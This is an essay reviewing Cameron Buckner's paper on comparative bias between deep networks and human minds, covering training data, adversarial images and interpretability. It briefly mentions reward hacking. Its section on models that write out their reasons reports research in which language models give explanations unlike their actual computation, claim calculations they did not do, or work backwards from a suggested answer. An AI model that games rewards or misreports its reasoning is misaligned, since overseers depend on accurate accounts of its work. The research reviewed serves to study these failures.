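# Cameron Buckner's "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?" and fair comparison between AI and human minds

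## What the paper argues and the bias it describes

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), by Cameron Buckner, is a philosophy paper about how to compare artificial intelligence fairly with human minds. Buckner, then at the University of Houston, had earlier written about animal minds, and he applies the methods of that field to deep neural networks. These are programs made of many layers of simple connected units, and they learn the strengths of the connections from data. By the time he wrote, such networks could label photographs about as well as people and beat human masters at chess and Go. Some researchers had begun to treat them as models of human perception, but critics objected that the networks' processing is fundamentally unlike human thought. Buckner answers four of the critics' arguments. He maintains that in each one, the critics compare the machine with an inflated picture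 of human ability.

The critics say that networks need far more training data than people, who sometimes seem to learn a new category from a single example. They also say that slight changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mislabel it with great confidence. They argue that nobody can interpret a network, since it may contain billions of adjustable numbers with no obvious individual meaning, and that networks trained by reward tend to "reward hack", getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The two influential reviews Buckner mainly has in mind are *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016, journal version 2017), by Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, and *Deep Learning* (2018), by Gary Marcus.

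In 2019 Buckner posted drafts of the paper under the title *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. In them he answered only the criticisms about data, altered images and interpretation. In the final version, published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in September 2023, he also answers the criticism about reward hacking and discusses what comparisons between minds are for.

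Buckner argues that these four criticisms fail to show a fundamental difference between networks and people. He does not try to prove that networks are intelligent or that they think as people do. He offers the mirror in his title as a replacement for the critics' "black box", and suggests that people who look closely at a machine's faults will see their own faults too.

### Bias in the study of animal minds

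Comparative bias is a systematic error in comparing the abilities of different kinds of agent, such as humans, animals and machines. Psychologists who study animals first worried about anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to a nonhuman on insufficient evidence. For example, C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, had a dog that learned to open a garden gate after lifting the latch with its head by accident. To someone who hadn't seen it learn, the dog could seem to understand latches.

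His remedy, Morgan's Canon, is a rule against explaining behaviour by higher mental processes when lower ones explain it adequately. Buckner explains in his draft that "lower" usually covers reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning, and that experimenters try to devise a task an animal couldn't solve by any of these. Many psychologists read the rule strongly and accept the lower explanation by default. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner prefers a weaker reading, in which the question stays open if either kind of process could explain a result.

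The Canon protects against giving animals too much credit. It does nothing about giving them too little, and that is the mistake Buckner's 2013 paper is about. He starts from anthropocentrism, treating the human way of doing something as the standard without justification, and finds three forms of it:

- **Methodological.** Researchers test animals on tasks at which humans excel, without regard to how the animal lives or what it does well.
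- **Evaluative.** They count an animal as intelligent or interesting only if it behaves like a person.
- **Semantic.** They define a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability satisfies it.

The semantic form interests Buckner most, because no experiment can correct it. His main example is "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. Penn and Povinelli, two leading sceptics about theory of mind in animals, used "ms" for a state in one creature that carries information about another creature's mental state. They required only that the two vary together "in a generally reliable manner". Requiring perfect reliability would be too strict, since people constantly misjudge each other.

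An animal can also do well with an unreliable detector. Suppose that running away needlessly does a subordinate animal 1 unit of harm and that missing a dominant animal's anger does it 100. Running is then better whenever the chance of anger exceeds 1 in 100, so an alarm that is usually false is still worth having. Low reliability may therefore be a good trade-off rather than a sign that the animal lacks a capacity.

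Buckner therefore distinguishes three versions of the notation. Plain "ms" leaves the required reliability unspecified, "ms+" requires typical human reliability, and "ms++" requires the top of the human range. Insisting on ms+ is semantic anthropocentrism, which he thinks is sometimes defensible. For example, a language with recursive grammar is probably unique to humans, and a definition of it will have to reflect that. Insisting on ms++ in the belief that ordinary people routinely perform at that level combines semantic anthropocentrism with an exaggerated view of what humans typically do, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

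Buckner argues that people exaggerate human abilities because introspection and cultural tradition make human thought seem more rational and self-aware than experiments find it to be. He also cites a meta-analysis by Malle, Knobe and Nelson, which found that people tend to explain their own behaviour by beliefs and desires and other people's by background, personality and circumstances. They explain a laboratory animal's behaviour the way they explain other people's. Buckner grants that a biased reasoner can still reach the right answer, but without adequate evidence for it.

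### The chimpanzee dispute

Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. *Vicarious representation*, a paper on social cognition, describes the key experiment. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other, and the subordinate strongly prefers that piece.

Defenders of chimpanzee theory of mind conclude that the subordinate takes account of what its rival sees. Penn and Povinelli answer that it may only be reading behaviour, sorting scenes by posture and direction of gaze and responding to what usually follows. Both sides accept much of the data, including that chimpanzees respond well to what others perceive when they compete and largely fail when they have to cooperate. They disagree about whether this mixed record shows a theory of mind. In a 2008 passage quoted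 in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Call and Tomasello said that chimpanzees definitely have one if the term is construed broadly, but perhaps not if it is construed narrowly, as requiring an understanding of false beliefs.

Penn and Povinelli require the ability to reason about the causal role of a mental state across very different situations. But Povinelli himself has conceded that people do not rely on this ability in most everyday dealings. Buckner argues that a definition at the ms++ level therefore excludes most of human social life along with the chimpanzee's. He would judge rival definitions by their scope (how many cases a term covers) and their power (how much it explains about each case). A definition that cleanly separates people from chimpanzees gains power, but it loses much of its scope if the term then applies only to rare feats, even among people.

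An inflated view of human abilities also makes unequal experiments seem harmless. If human social understanding worked equally well in any setting, the test setting would hardly matter. The primatologist Christophe Boesch thought it mattered a great deal. In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), he objected to comparing captive chimpanzees with middle-class Western people under badly matched procedures. Buckner takes the following contrasts from Boesch.

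| Condition | Humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Way of life | Free-ranging | Captive |
| Partner in the test | Own species | Another species |
| Company | Parent nearby, or a known caregiver's lap | No parent; strangers behind Plexiglas |
| Materials | Familiar from their culture | Unfamiliar and artificial |

Tomasello and Call (2008) disputed this complaint in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replying that experimenters already control for most of these differences, including the species of the experimenter. They also knew of no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and cited some evidence that captive apes have more, especially when people raise them. Buckner therefore makes the matter sound more settled than it was when he writes in 2021 that psychologists now generally see such inequalities as mistakes.

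A different example supports Buckner's argument better. Povinelli and Eddy reported in 1996 that their chimpanzees failed a range of theory-of-mind tasks. In 2008 Bulloch and colleagues reported that other chimpanzees had passed some of the same tasks, and suggested that these animals had more experience working with people. If that is the reason, the earlier failure reflected upbringing at least as much as capacity. Tomasello and Call's own remark about human-raised apes supports the same conclusion.

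### Hume's Dictum

To correct this bias, Buckner draws on David Hume, who complained in 1739 that philosophers explained the mind by assuming thinking too refined for animals, and even for children and ordinary people. Buckner turns the complaint into a rule he calls Hume's Dictum. Its "equal skepticism" clause requires researchers to apply the criteria for a shared ability as sceptically to humans as to nonhumans.

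Under this rule, experimenters should avoid tests that depend on speech, unless speech is part of the ability being tested, and should give animals a learning history as close as possible to that of the human subjects. They should treat people's reports about their own thinking as behaviour that may mislead, and use what children and ordinary adults typically do as the standard.

The result of the comparison depends on the age of the humans tested. At six months, theory of mind will almost certainly turn out to be common to humans and animals, while at twenty years it will be uniquely human. Boesch adds that performance at a given age varies between populations. Most middle-class Western children pass the standard false-belief test by the age of four, but children in some other populations pass much later, or had still not passed at the oldest ages tested. Buckner would decide case by case,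 preferring ages before children have had training that nobody could reproduce for an animal. That is sensible, but it leaves "typical human performance" a matter of judgement.

Hume's Dictum and Morgan's Canon are compatible because the Dictum governs the choice of criteria before an experiment, while the Canon governs how the experimenter interprets the result. Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, agrees that psychologists who apply the Canon only to animals bias their science towards finding differences, and that applying it to people as well would easily reduce this bias. But Dewey sees no need for everyone to adopt one neutral rule, arguing that a field gains most when researchers with opposite leanings compete. This seems right for rival explanations of the same data. Competition helps less when the rivals mean different things by "theory of mind", because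 each side can keep claiming success by its own definition.

### Competence, performance and the purpose of a comparison

Even with a fair criterion, a test can hide an ability. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how well that capacity shows on a given occasion. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at an object resting on a surface. They expect unsupported objects to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. Buckner cites Firestone (2020), who argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

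Making a test fairer by removing an obstacle can also confirm that an animal or machine lacks an ability humans have. Chimpanzees cannot form the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its syntax. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) later applied the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*.

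Buckner accepts the distinction with a reservation. People can describe the same competence in different ways, and then a disagreement about what is worth explaining passes for a disagreement about facts. He therefore asks what a comparison is for, and lists five purposes:

- **Metaphysical:** to learn in what different ways intelligence can exist in nature or in artefacts.
- **Semantic:** to clarify vague concepts such as intelligence.
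- **Ethical or legal:** to decide what standing other kinds of agent should have.
- **Scientific modelling:** to explain human thought by building systems on different hypotheses and comparing them with people.
- **Engineering or medical:** to find substitutes for human labour, or to predict how a treatment will affect the brain before trying it on patients.

Some differences between networks and people matter for none of these purposes. For example, we shouldn't judge a network worse for needing electricity or better for not needing oxygen. Other differences matter for one purpose but not another. Suppose a network labels photographs as accurately as people do, but uses fine patterns that people cannot see. A company that wants photographs sorted may not care, but a psychologist who wants a model of human vision has to, because the network may reach the human answer in a way no human does.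 A lawyer asking whether the system could answer for its decisions would look at something else.

Buckner concludes that researchers who aim to model human cognition should not try to build networks free of all four faults, since people are not free of them either. An engineer may still have good reason to demand a machine that does better than a person.

### The form of the argument and what it leaves out

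With these pieces in place, the argument about networks takes the same form in each of the four cases:

1. A critic points to a feature of networks that people supposedly lack, and infers that networks and people process information in fundamentally different ways.
2. A fair appraisal of people removes the contrast, because people have the feature too or because the comparison held the two to unequal terms.
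3. The feature therefore does not show a fundamental difference.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which needs separate evidence for each criticism. For the criticisms about data and images, Buckner mostly disputes the terms of the comparison, while for those about opacity and reward he mostly argues that people share the fault. Step 3 is modest because two systems can share a weakness for unrelated reasons, so answering the critic is not yet evidence that networks are like people. A critic may also accept that people have the feature but reply that networks have far more of it, and Buckner can answer that only with measurements.

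Buckner also leaves open whether networks may be unable to compose new representations on the fly, transfer what they have learned to radically different tasks, or tell causation from correlation. He treats all three as empirical questions, though he expects comparative bias to distort those debates too. This limits how much of the critics' case he can claim to have answered. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists Marcus's ten challenges to deep learning, which include data hunger and lack of transparency, but also limited transfer, trouble with hierarchical structure and failure to separate causation from correlation. Marcus could concede every point Buckner contests and still keep a good part of his argument.

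The paper's other large omission is language. Buckner thinks the evaluation of language models deserves its own article or book, and the most advanced model he mentions is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He says the same biases appear in evaluations of language, including the Turing test, but he draws his cases from perception and game-playing.

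## Whether networks need more data than people and see images differently

Before answering the complaint that networks need more data than people, Buckner sets out the evidence for it. Engineers usually train image-labelling networks on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs hand-sorted into more than 20,000 kinds of object. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from over 160,000 stored games by strong human players and then from more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Critics also cite Lake and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that people who have seen an unfamiliar handwritten character once can recognise it again and work out its pen strokes.

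### Counting a child's examples

Buckner replies that the critics count examples differently for humans and networks. People usually count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, but the infant sees the toy from many angles, and each view could train the visual cortex separately. Studies of film suggest that human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, since people stop seeing continuous movement below that rate. Sleep and daydreaming add more examples, because the brain replays past experiences and sometimes recombines them. Recordings from rats' brain cells, for example, show sleeping rats mentally exploring maze routes they had never taken. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

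Ten minutes is 600 seconds, which gives 6,000 to 7,200 visual frames. Reaching even 20,000 would require another 13,000 or 14,000 from replay, or roughly two repeats of every frame. Buckner cites evidence that the brain keeps replaying memories for months or years, so this isn't absurd, but he gives no rate for the replay.

At 10 frames a second and 12 waking hours a day, a child sees 432,000 frames a day and passes ImageNet's 14 million images in about 32 days. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, while ImageNet's labelled photographs show thousands of kinds of object in different settings.

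Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, came close to testing this directly. He trained networks on 1,301 hours of video, about half from head-mounted cameras and half from feature films. Sampled at five frames a second, the video yielded 23 million frames, more than the number of images in ImageNet. The networks learned without labels, in one version by identifying which five-minute segment a frame came from. Orhan then gave them 13,000 labelled photographs, the same number that human participants had received in an earlier study, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet categories.

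The right answer was among the networks' top five guesses about 43% of the time. Orhan took 90% as a lower bound for people. Networks of the same design get about 94% after training on the full labelled set for those categories, roughly 1.3 million photographs, so a frame of video is much less useful for training than a chosen and labelled picture. He extrapolated from smaller samples of the video and estimated that the networks would need between a million and a billion years of it to match people.

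Doubling the number of labelled photographs cut that estimate by a factor of a hundred or more, and Orhan points out that the human participants had surely met labelled examples of many categories before the study. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023), he also enlarged the networks and the images, both of which had been tiny by the standards of the brain and the eye. From 78 trained networks, he projected that a larger one could reach 93.6% after 20,000 hours of video, which is 2.3 years round the clock or about four and a half years at 12 hours a day.

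This is a projection, and it depends on the larger supply of labels. With only as many labels as the human participants had, the projected score is 83.5%, and the best network he trained scored 59.8%. Still, the drop from a million years to a few years shows how much the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed. This supports Buckner's general point about unequal terms, but not his way of counting.

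Some evidence supports Buckner's view that moving images teach more than still ones. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Networks trained on the video formed more accurate and robust representations of objects than networks trained on the same material as still images. But if the gain comes from how one frame follows another, it is a poor reason for counting each frame as an independent example.

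### Go, words and earlier practice

Counting frames doesn't narrow the gap between Lee and AlphaGo, because counting Go positions instead of games raises both totals by the same factor. Lee would still have had to replay each of his games 2,000 times in his head to match AlphaGo's 100 million games. He had presumably studied other people's games too, but Buckner offers no evidence that study and replay together come close to that number.

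Language is an equally difficult case. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child receives less than 100 million words of input and say that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Even if a child mentally replayed every word ten times, the model would still have had at least 100 times as many.

Buckner's argument about one-shot learning is stronger. Critics discount networks that learn from a single example because those networks have had extensive earlier training, but an adult who learns a new character from one example has also spent years reading and writing other characters. Rival Bayesian programs that model this ability also start with a good deal of knowledge that their programmers put in by hand. Buckner doubts that the human genome has room for such specific knowledge, and argues that nobody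 can use the comparison to criticize networks until someone has counted how much practice people have had. This seems right, but without that count he also can't conclude that people and networks need the same amount of data.

### Networks that get a child's share of data

Giving a network roughly what a child gets and seeing what it learns is a better test than recounting. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, does this with text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) estimates that a child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years and 100 million by about age 12. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million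 by age five, so the conversion into years is rough.

The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. They treat about 90% as human level, though the human evaluators' pooled judgement reached 96%.

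That is close, but the models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these, and models hardly beat chance at forming questions, however many words they were trained on within the limit. Replacing encyclopaedia text with speech addressed to children made no consistent difference. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. Wilcox (2025) is more optimistic, concluding from the first BabyLM contest that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a human mind.

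Buckner's point about replay also applies to the contest. The organisers at first let models reread their text without limit, reasoning that people can keep learning from their memories. More rereading improved the scores. For the 2025 contest, they limited total exposure to ten times the word allowance, because dozens or hundreds of repeats seemed implausible for a child (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Bazin and colleagues think even ten passes give the model an unfair advantage over a child who hears each sentence once. Settling this would require measuring how much replay contributes to a child's language learning.

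Buckner's best evidence comes from video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used BabyView, a set of recordings from cameras worn by young children. They used 868 hours from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network received one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later. It had to learn how things move to fill in the rest of the second frame.

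Without any labels, the trained network could follow moving points, pick out whole objects and judge with over 90% accuracy which of two points was farther away. It roughly matched several systems that had learned from labels for those tasks, though the best object-finding system beat it. A version that learned from 132 hours of one child's recordings did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once, in order of the child's age.

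Aw and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. They assumed people would do almost perfectly and used the specialised systems as a stand-in. They also designed by hand the procedures for getting answers out of the network, which they compare to circuits that evolution might have built into the brain. Even so, the result counts strongly against the idea that networks always need inhuman amounts of data to see. The training task mattered a great deal, since networks did substantially worse when the researchers hid equal parts of both frames.

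Aw and colleagues leave open how a child learns the names of things. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to teach networks to do this using 863 hours of BabyView recordings, including the speech. They trained two kinds of model, one to match pictures with the right words and one to write captions. They also trained both kinds on three other collections of roughly equal size, then tested every model on about 3,700 items covering words and grammar, where guessing gives 50%. They also measured how closely the words in each collection matched what was in view.

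| Training material | Fit between words and pictures (0 to 1) | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost nothing about language from the children's recordings. The amount of material can't be the whole explanation, because they learned much more from the captioned photographs. The matching model scored 61.2% even after the researchers had randomly reassigned three quarters of the captions. Parents often talk about things that are out of sight or that happened a minute ago, and children learn from this anyway. Lin and colleagues suggest that children use gaze, pointing and memory of recent events. A child can also pick up a toy and hand it to someone, while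 the network only receives recordings, so the comparison is still not quite equal.

Buckner was therefore right that the critics' totals do not show a large general gap between networks and people. A suitable network can learn a great deal about basic vision from as much experience as a child gets. But for grammar and the names of things, the gap remains even when the totals are similar, so counting the child's examples differently will not remove it.

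### Altered and meaningless pictures

The complaint about images starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs made or chosen so that a network misclassifies them or confidently labels something that looks meaningless to people. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Some attacks change a single pixel, and others use one pattern that makes a network mislabel almost any photograph.

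Slightly rotating, rescaling or smoothing a picture defeats many of these attacks, which suggests that the networks are too sensitive to exact pixel values. "Rubbish images" are harder to explain away. They look like static or abstract patterns to people, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. The same defences work less well against them, and other networks with different designs and training often give them the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the altered panda, compared such a network to a Potemkin village, because it is convincing only on ordinary photographs.

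Buckner's answer draws on experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019). In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they showed people adversarial images from five collections and asked them to guess which label a network had chosen. Across eight experiments, people picked the network's label more often than they would have by chance, even for images that earlier researchers had called unrecognisable to humans.

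Buckner distinguishes looking like a thing from looking to be one. An inkblot can look like a duck without anyone taking it for a duck. A person can also say that a picture is nothing in particular, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and were not trained to reject a picture. On this account, the network may detect the same resemblance a person does but have no way to indicate that it is only a resemblance. Buckner adds that young children and adult chimpanzees also find this distinction difficult.

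The experiment now looks like weak evidence of shared perception. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across people and images. They thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. If a pattern is mostly yellow and only one of the labels names something yellow, a person can choose correctly without seeing any object in the pattern.

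They then ran five experiments, varying the images, the available labels, the method of making the images and the networks' training data. When they controlled these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. People seldom agreed with the networks even on images that several networks had confidently labelled the same way, especially when more than one option shared the image's superficial features. So Zhou and Firestone showed that people can often guess a network's answer from a short list, which is a weaker finding than Buckner needs.

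There is better evidence that altered photographs such as the panda mislead people as well as networks, but the effect on people is milder. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that changes designed to fool networks could also mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. One of their altered cats often passed for a dog. Buckner called this line of evidence "still-controversial". Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later found that such alterations do influence human judgement. But that influence falls far short of making people confidently call an elephant a clock, which is the sort of mistake the paper describes in networks. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks and the human brain represent adversarial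 images differently.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who worked with Dujmović on the retest, objects more generally. In a 2023 paper discussed in the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), he and his colleagues call the evidence that networks recognise objects as people do "remarkably weak". They want severe tests, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail. Asking people to choose between one plausible label and several implausible ones is not a severe test of whether they see what a network sees.

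In a longer article the same year, *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues argued that a network can predict human responses or brain activity well while relying on quite different features of the image from those people use. Golan and colleagues replied in a commentary that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the research programme, since one network's failure need not count against the next, but it doesn't establish that any existing network sees as people do.

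In a newer study, Aw and colleagues found that the early layers of their child-video network were enough to predict activity in the brain's early visual areas, while later areas required deeper layers. This is a real similarity in organisation, but by Bowers's standard, researchers still need to change particular features of an image and check whether the brain and the network respond alike.

Buckner has another defence, which works even if people don't make the same error. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained networks entirely on adversarial images, using the wrong labels that another network had given them. Those labels would have looked wrong to a person, yet the networks then classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers instead took ordinary training pictures and removed the features that make networks vulnerable, performance on natural images fell. The fine patterns that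 make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon therefore seem to be real regularities that help predict what a photograph shows, even though people don't use them.

This is a good answer to the charge of fakery. A network that finds a useful pattern people miss has learned something real, and Buckner suggests that similar patterns may help networks predict how proteins fold. But the answer also implies that networks and people respond to different patterns, which is in tension with the inkblot argument that both respond to the same resemblances. The evidence since 2019 favours Buckner's view that networks learn something real, but it also favours his critics' view that networks don't see as people do.

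## Whether networks are more opaque than people and more prone to exploit rewards

Governments have taken up the critics' complaint that nobody can interpret a large network. The US defence research agency DARPA challenged researchers to build "explainable AI", and European data protection law is often read as giving people a right to an explanation when an algorithm uses their data to make a decision. Buckner replies that opacity counts against networks only if some alternative is more transparent, and that critics usually have an adult human in mind as the alternative.

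### Causes and justifications

Buckner separates explanatory questions about a decision from justificatory ones. Explanatory questions are about what caused the decision, including what evidence the system acted on. Justificatory questions are about whether it was right and when people should trust the system. If a bank's network refuses a loan, an engineer might trace the refusal to particular connections in the network without learning whether it was reasonable. Someone might also give a good argument for the refusal that has nothing to do with what caused it. Buckner thinks critics confuse the two kinds of question because they assume that people who justify a decision are also reporting its cause.

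One way to investigate the causes of a network's behavior is to adjust a picture until it excites a single unit as much as possible. Google researchers who tried this got odd hybrids such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which made the network's processing look alien. But when Ponce and colleagues did the same with a neuron in a live monkey in 2019, the pictures were similarly strange. This is a good reason not to infer an alien mind from strange pictures, though it doesn't show whether a brain or a network is easier to understand.

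On justifications, Buckner cites a 2018 experiment by Ehsan and colleagues with Frogger, a video game about crossing a busy road. The researchers recorded people explaining their moves and trained a system to attach similar explanations to a game-playing network's moves. Other people then compared these explanations with two alternatives, an announcement of each move and the network's numerical confidence in it. They liked the humanlike explanations best and the numbers least, although the numbers were probably closest to what had caused the moves.

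People's explanations can be just as disconnected from the real causes of their behavior. Some patients have had the connection between the two halves of their brain cut to reduce seizures. If experimenters show only the right half an instruction to walk, the patient gets up. The left half, which handles most language, has not seen the instruction, but the patient may say he wanted to get a Coke. In choice-blindness experiments, people with ordinary brains look at photographs of two faces and choose the more attractive one, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Most people don't notice, and they readily explain why they chose the face they had actually rejected.

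Buckner concludes that networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds lack. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion for regulators in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argued that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and that explanations of AI decisions should offer the kind of practical reasons people give, not an account of the system's "architectural innards". This is the equal opacity argument, which holds that human decisions are as opaque as AI decisions.

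However, the human evidence comes from patients who had brain surgery and from experiments that used conjuring tricks. It shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often the reasons they give in everyday life are wrong.

### Living up to a reason

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) is the most direct reply. Peters accepts that people often don't know why they made a decision, but argues that giving a reason changes what they do next. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience commits herself to treating other applicants the same way, and people will criticise her if she doesn't. If she keeps to that commitment, lack of experience becomes a real cause of her later decisions, even if it played no part in the first.

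Follow-up studies of choice blindness support Buckner. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same faces again, those who had been tricked into defending a face they hadn't chosen now chose it. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many accepted and defended the false position, and their views were still shifted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

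The AI explanation systems that Peters discusses have no such effect on the network they explain. One of them, LIME, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. It can then list the factors that seem to matter most, but it doesn't change the network. Suppose a network relies on ethnicity to predict which released prisoners will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation system may list age instead, and that explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who gave the same wrong explanation could at least make it true by starting to decide by age. Engineers choose complex networks for their accuracy, so forcing the network to follow the simpler explanation would defeat the purpose of using it.

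The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The follow-up studies show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but they don't show that people's stated reasons guide other decisions. Peters also infers that people usually act in line with the reasons they give, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But choice blindness suggests that people can miss even their own inconsistency. And a reason that becomes true later doesn't help the first applicant, who wanted to know why the recruiter had rejected her. Peters himself claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he knew of no study that had tested which kind of explanation predicts decisions better.

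### Models that write out their reasons

A language model can explain itself without a separate explanation system. It produces each word from the text so far, so a reason it writes before its answer can affect that answer. This allows the feedback that Peters found missing but doesn't guarantee that the reason is accurate.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a different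 process. The Frogger system similarly attached human explanations to moves that had other causes.

In that case the explanation came after the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before answering is only sometimes accurate, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

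*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions, without planted hints, and found that those trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful. Researchers can also test faithfulness by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A model's faithfulness on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will be faithful on another.

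Evidence is clearer that what a model has written affects what it does next. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice supposedly from another model, or no advice, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Like the people in the follow-up studies, it tended to stick to a choice it had made. But the effect depended on the answer being visible, whereas Strandberg's participants still held their new opinions a week later.

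Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in both people and models. Fifty people chose which of two AI-written answers they preferred and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%.

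The models seem better than people at recognizing their own choices, but the conditions were unequal. The models could still access both answers and their reasons, while the people could no longer compare the answers. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still resisted almost perfectly, so rereading their own reasons can't have been the only way models detected the trick.

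*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports a test closer to the human experiment. Researchers replaced a word in a model's own output. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies pointed out something odd, and almost none said that a word had been substituted. A model might instead call the word a typo or a playful choice of its own. Yet after the change, a measure of how unexpected the text was to the model rose in all 19 models. People may show a similar split, since Wu cites measurements of pupil size suggesting that some people who don't report a swap still register it.

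So Peters's contrast no longer holds for AI in general, because a language model's stated answers can shape its later ones, at least within a conversation. But a person or a model can be wrong about the original cause and still act consistently afterwards.

### Reasons to demand more of machines

Even if people and networks were equally opaque, it might be sensible to demand more transparency from networks. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people, after its control system received a false signal about the plane's angle and pushed the nose down. The most useful fact about the crash is that the design relied on a single sensor. The sort of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend, that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, would leave this out. Engineers can inspect and change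 a design much more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this also makes them more responsible for it.

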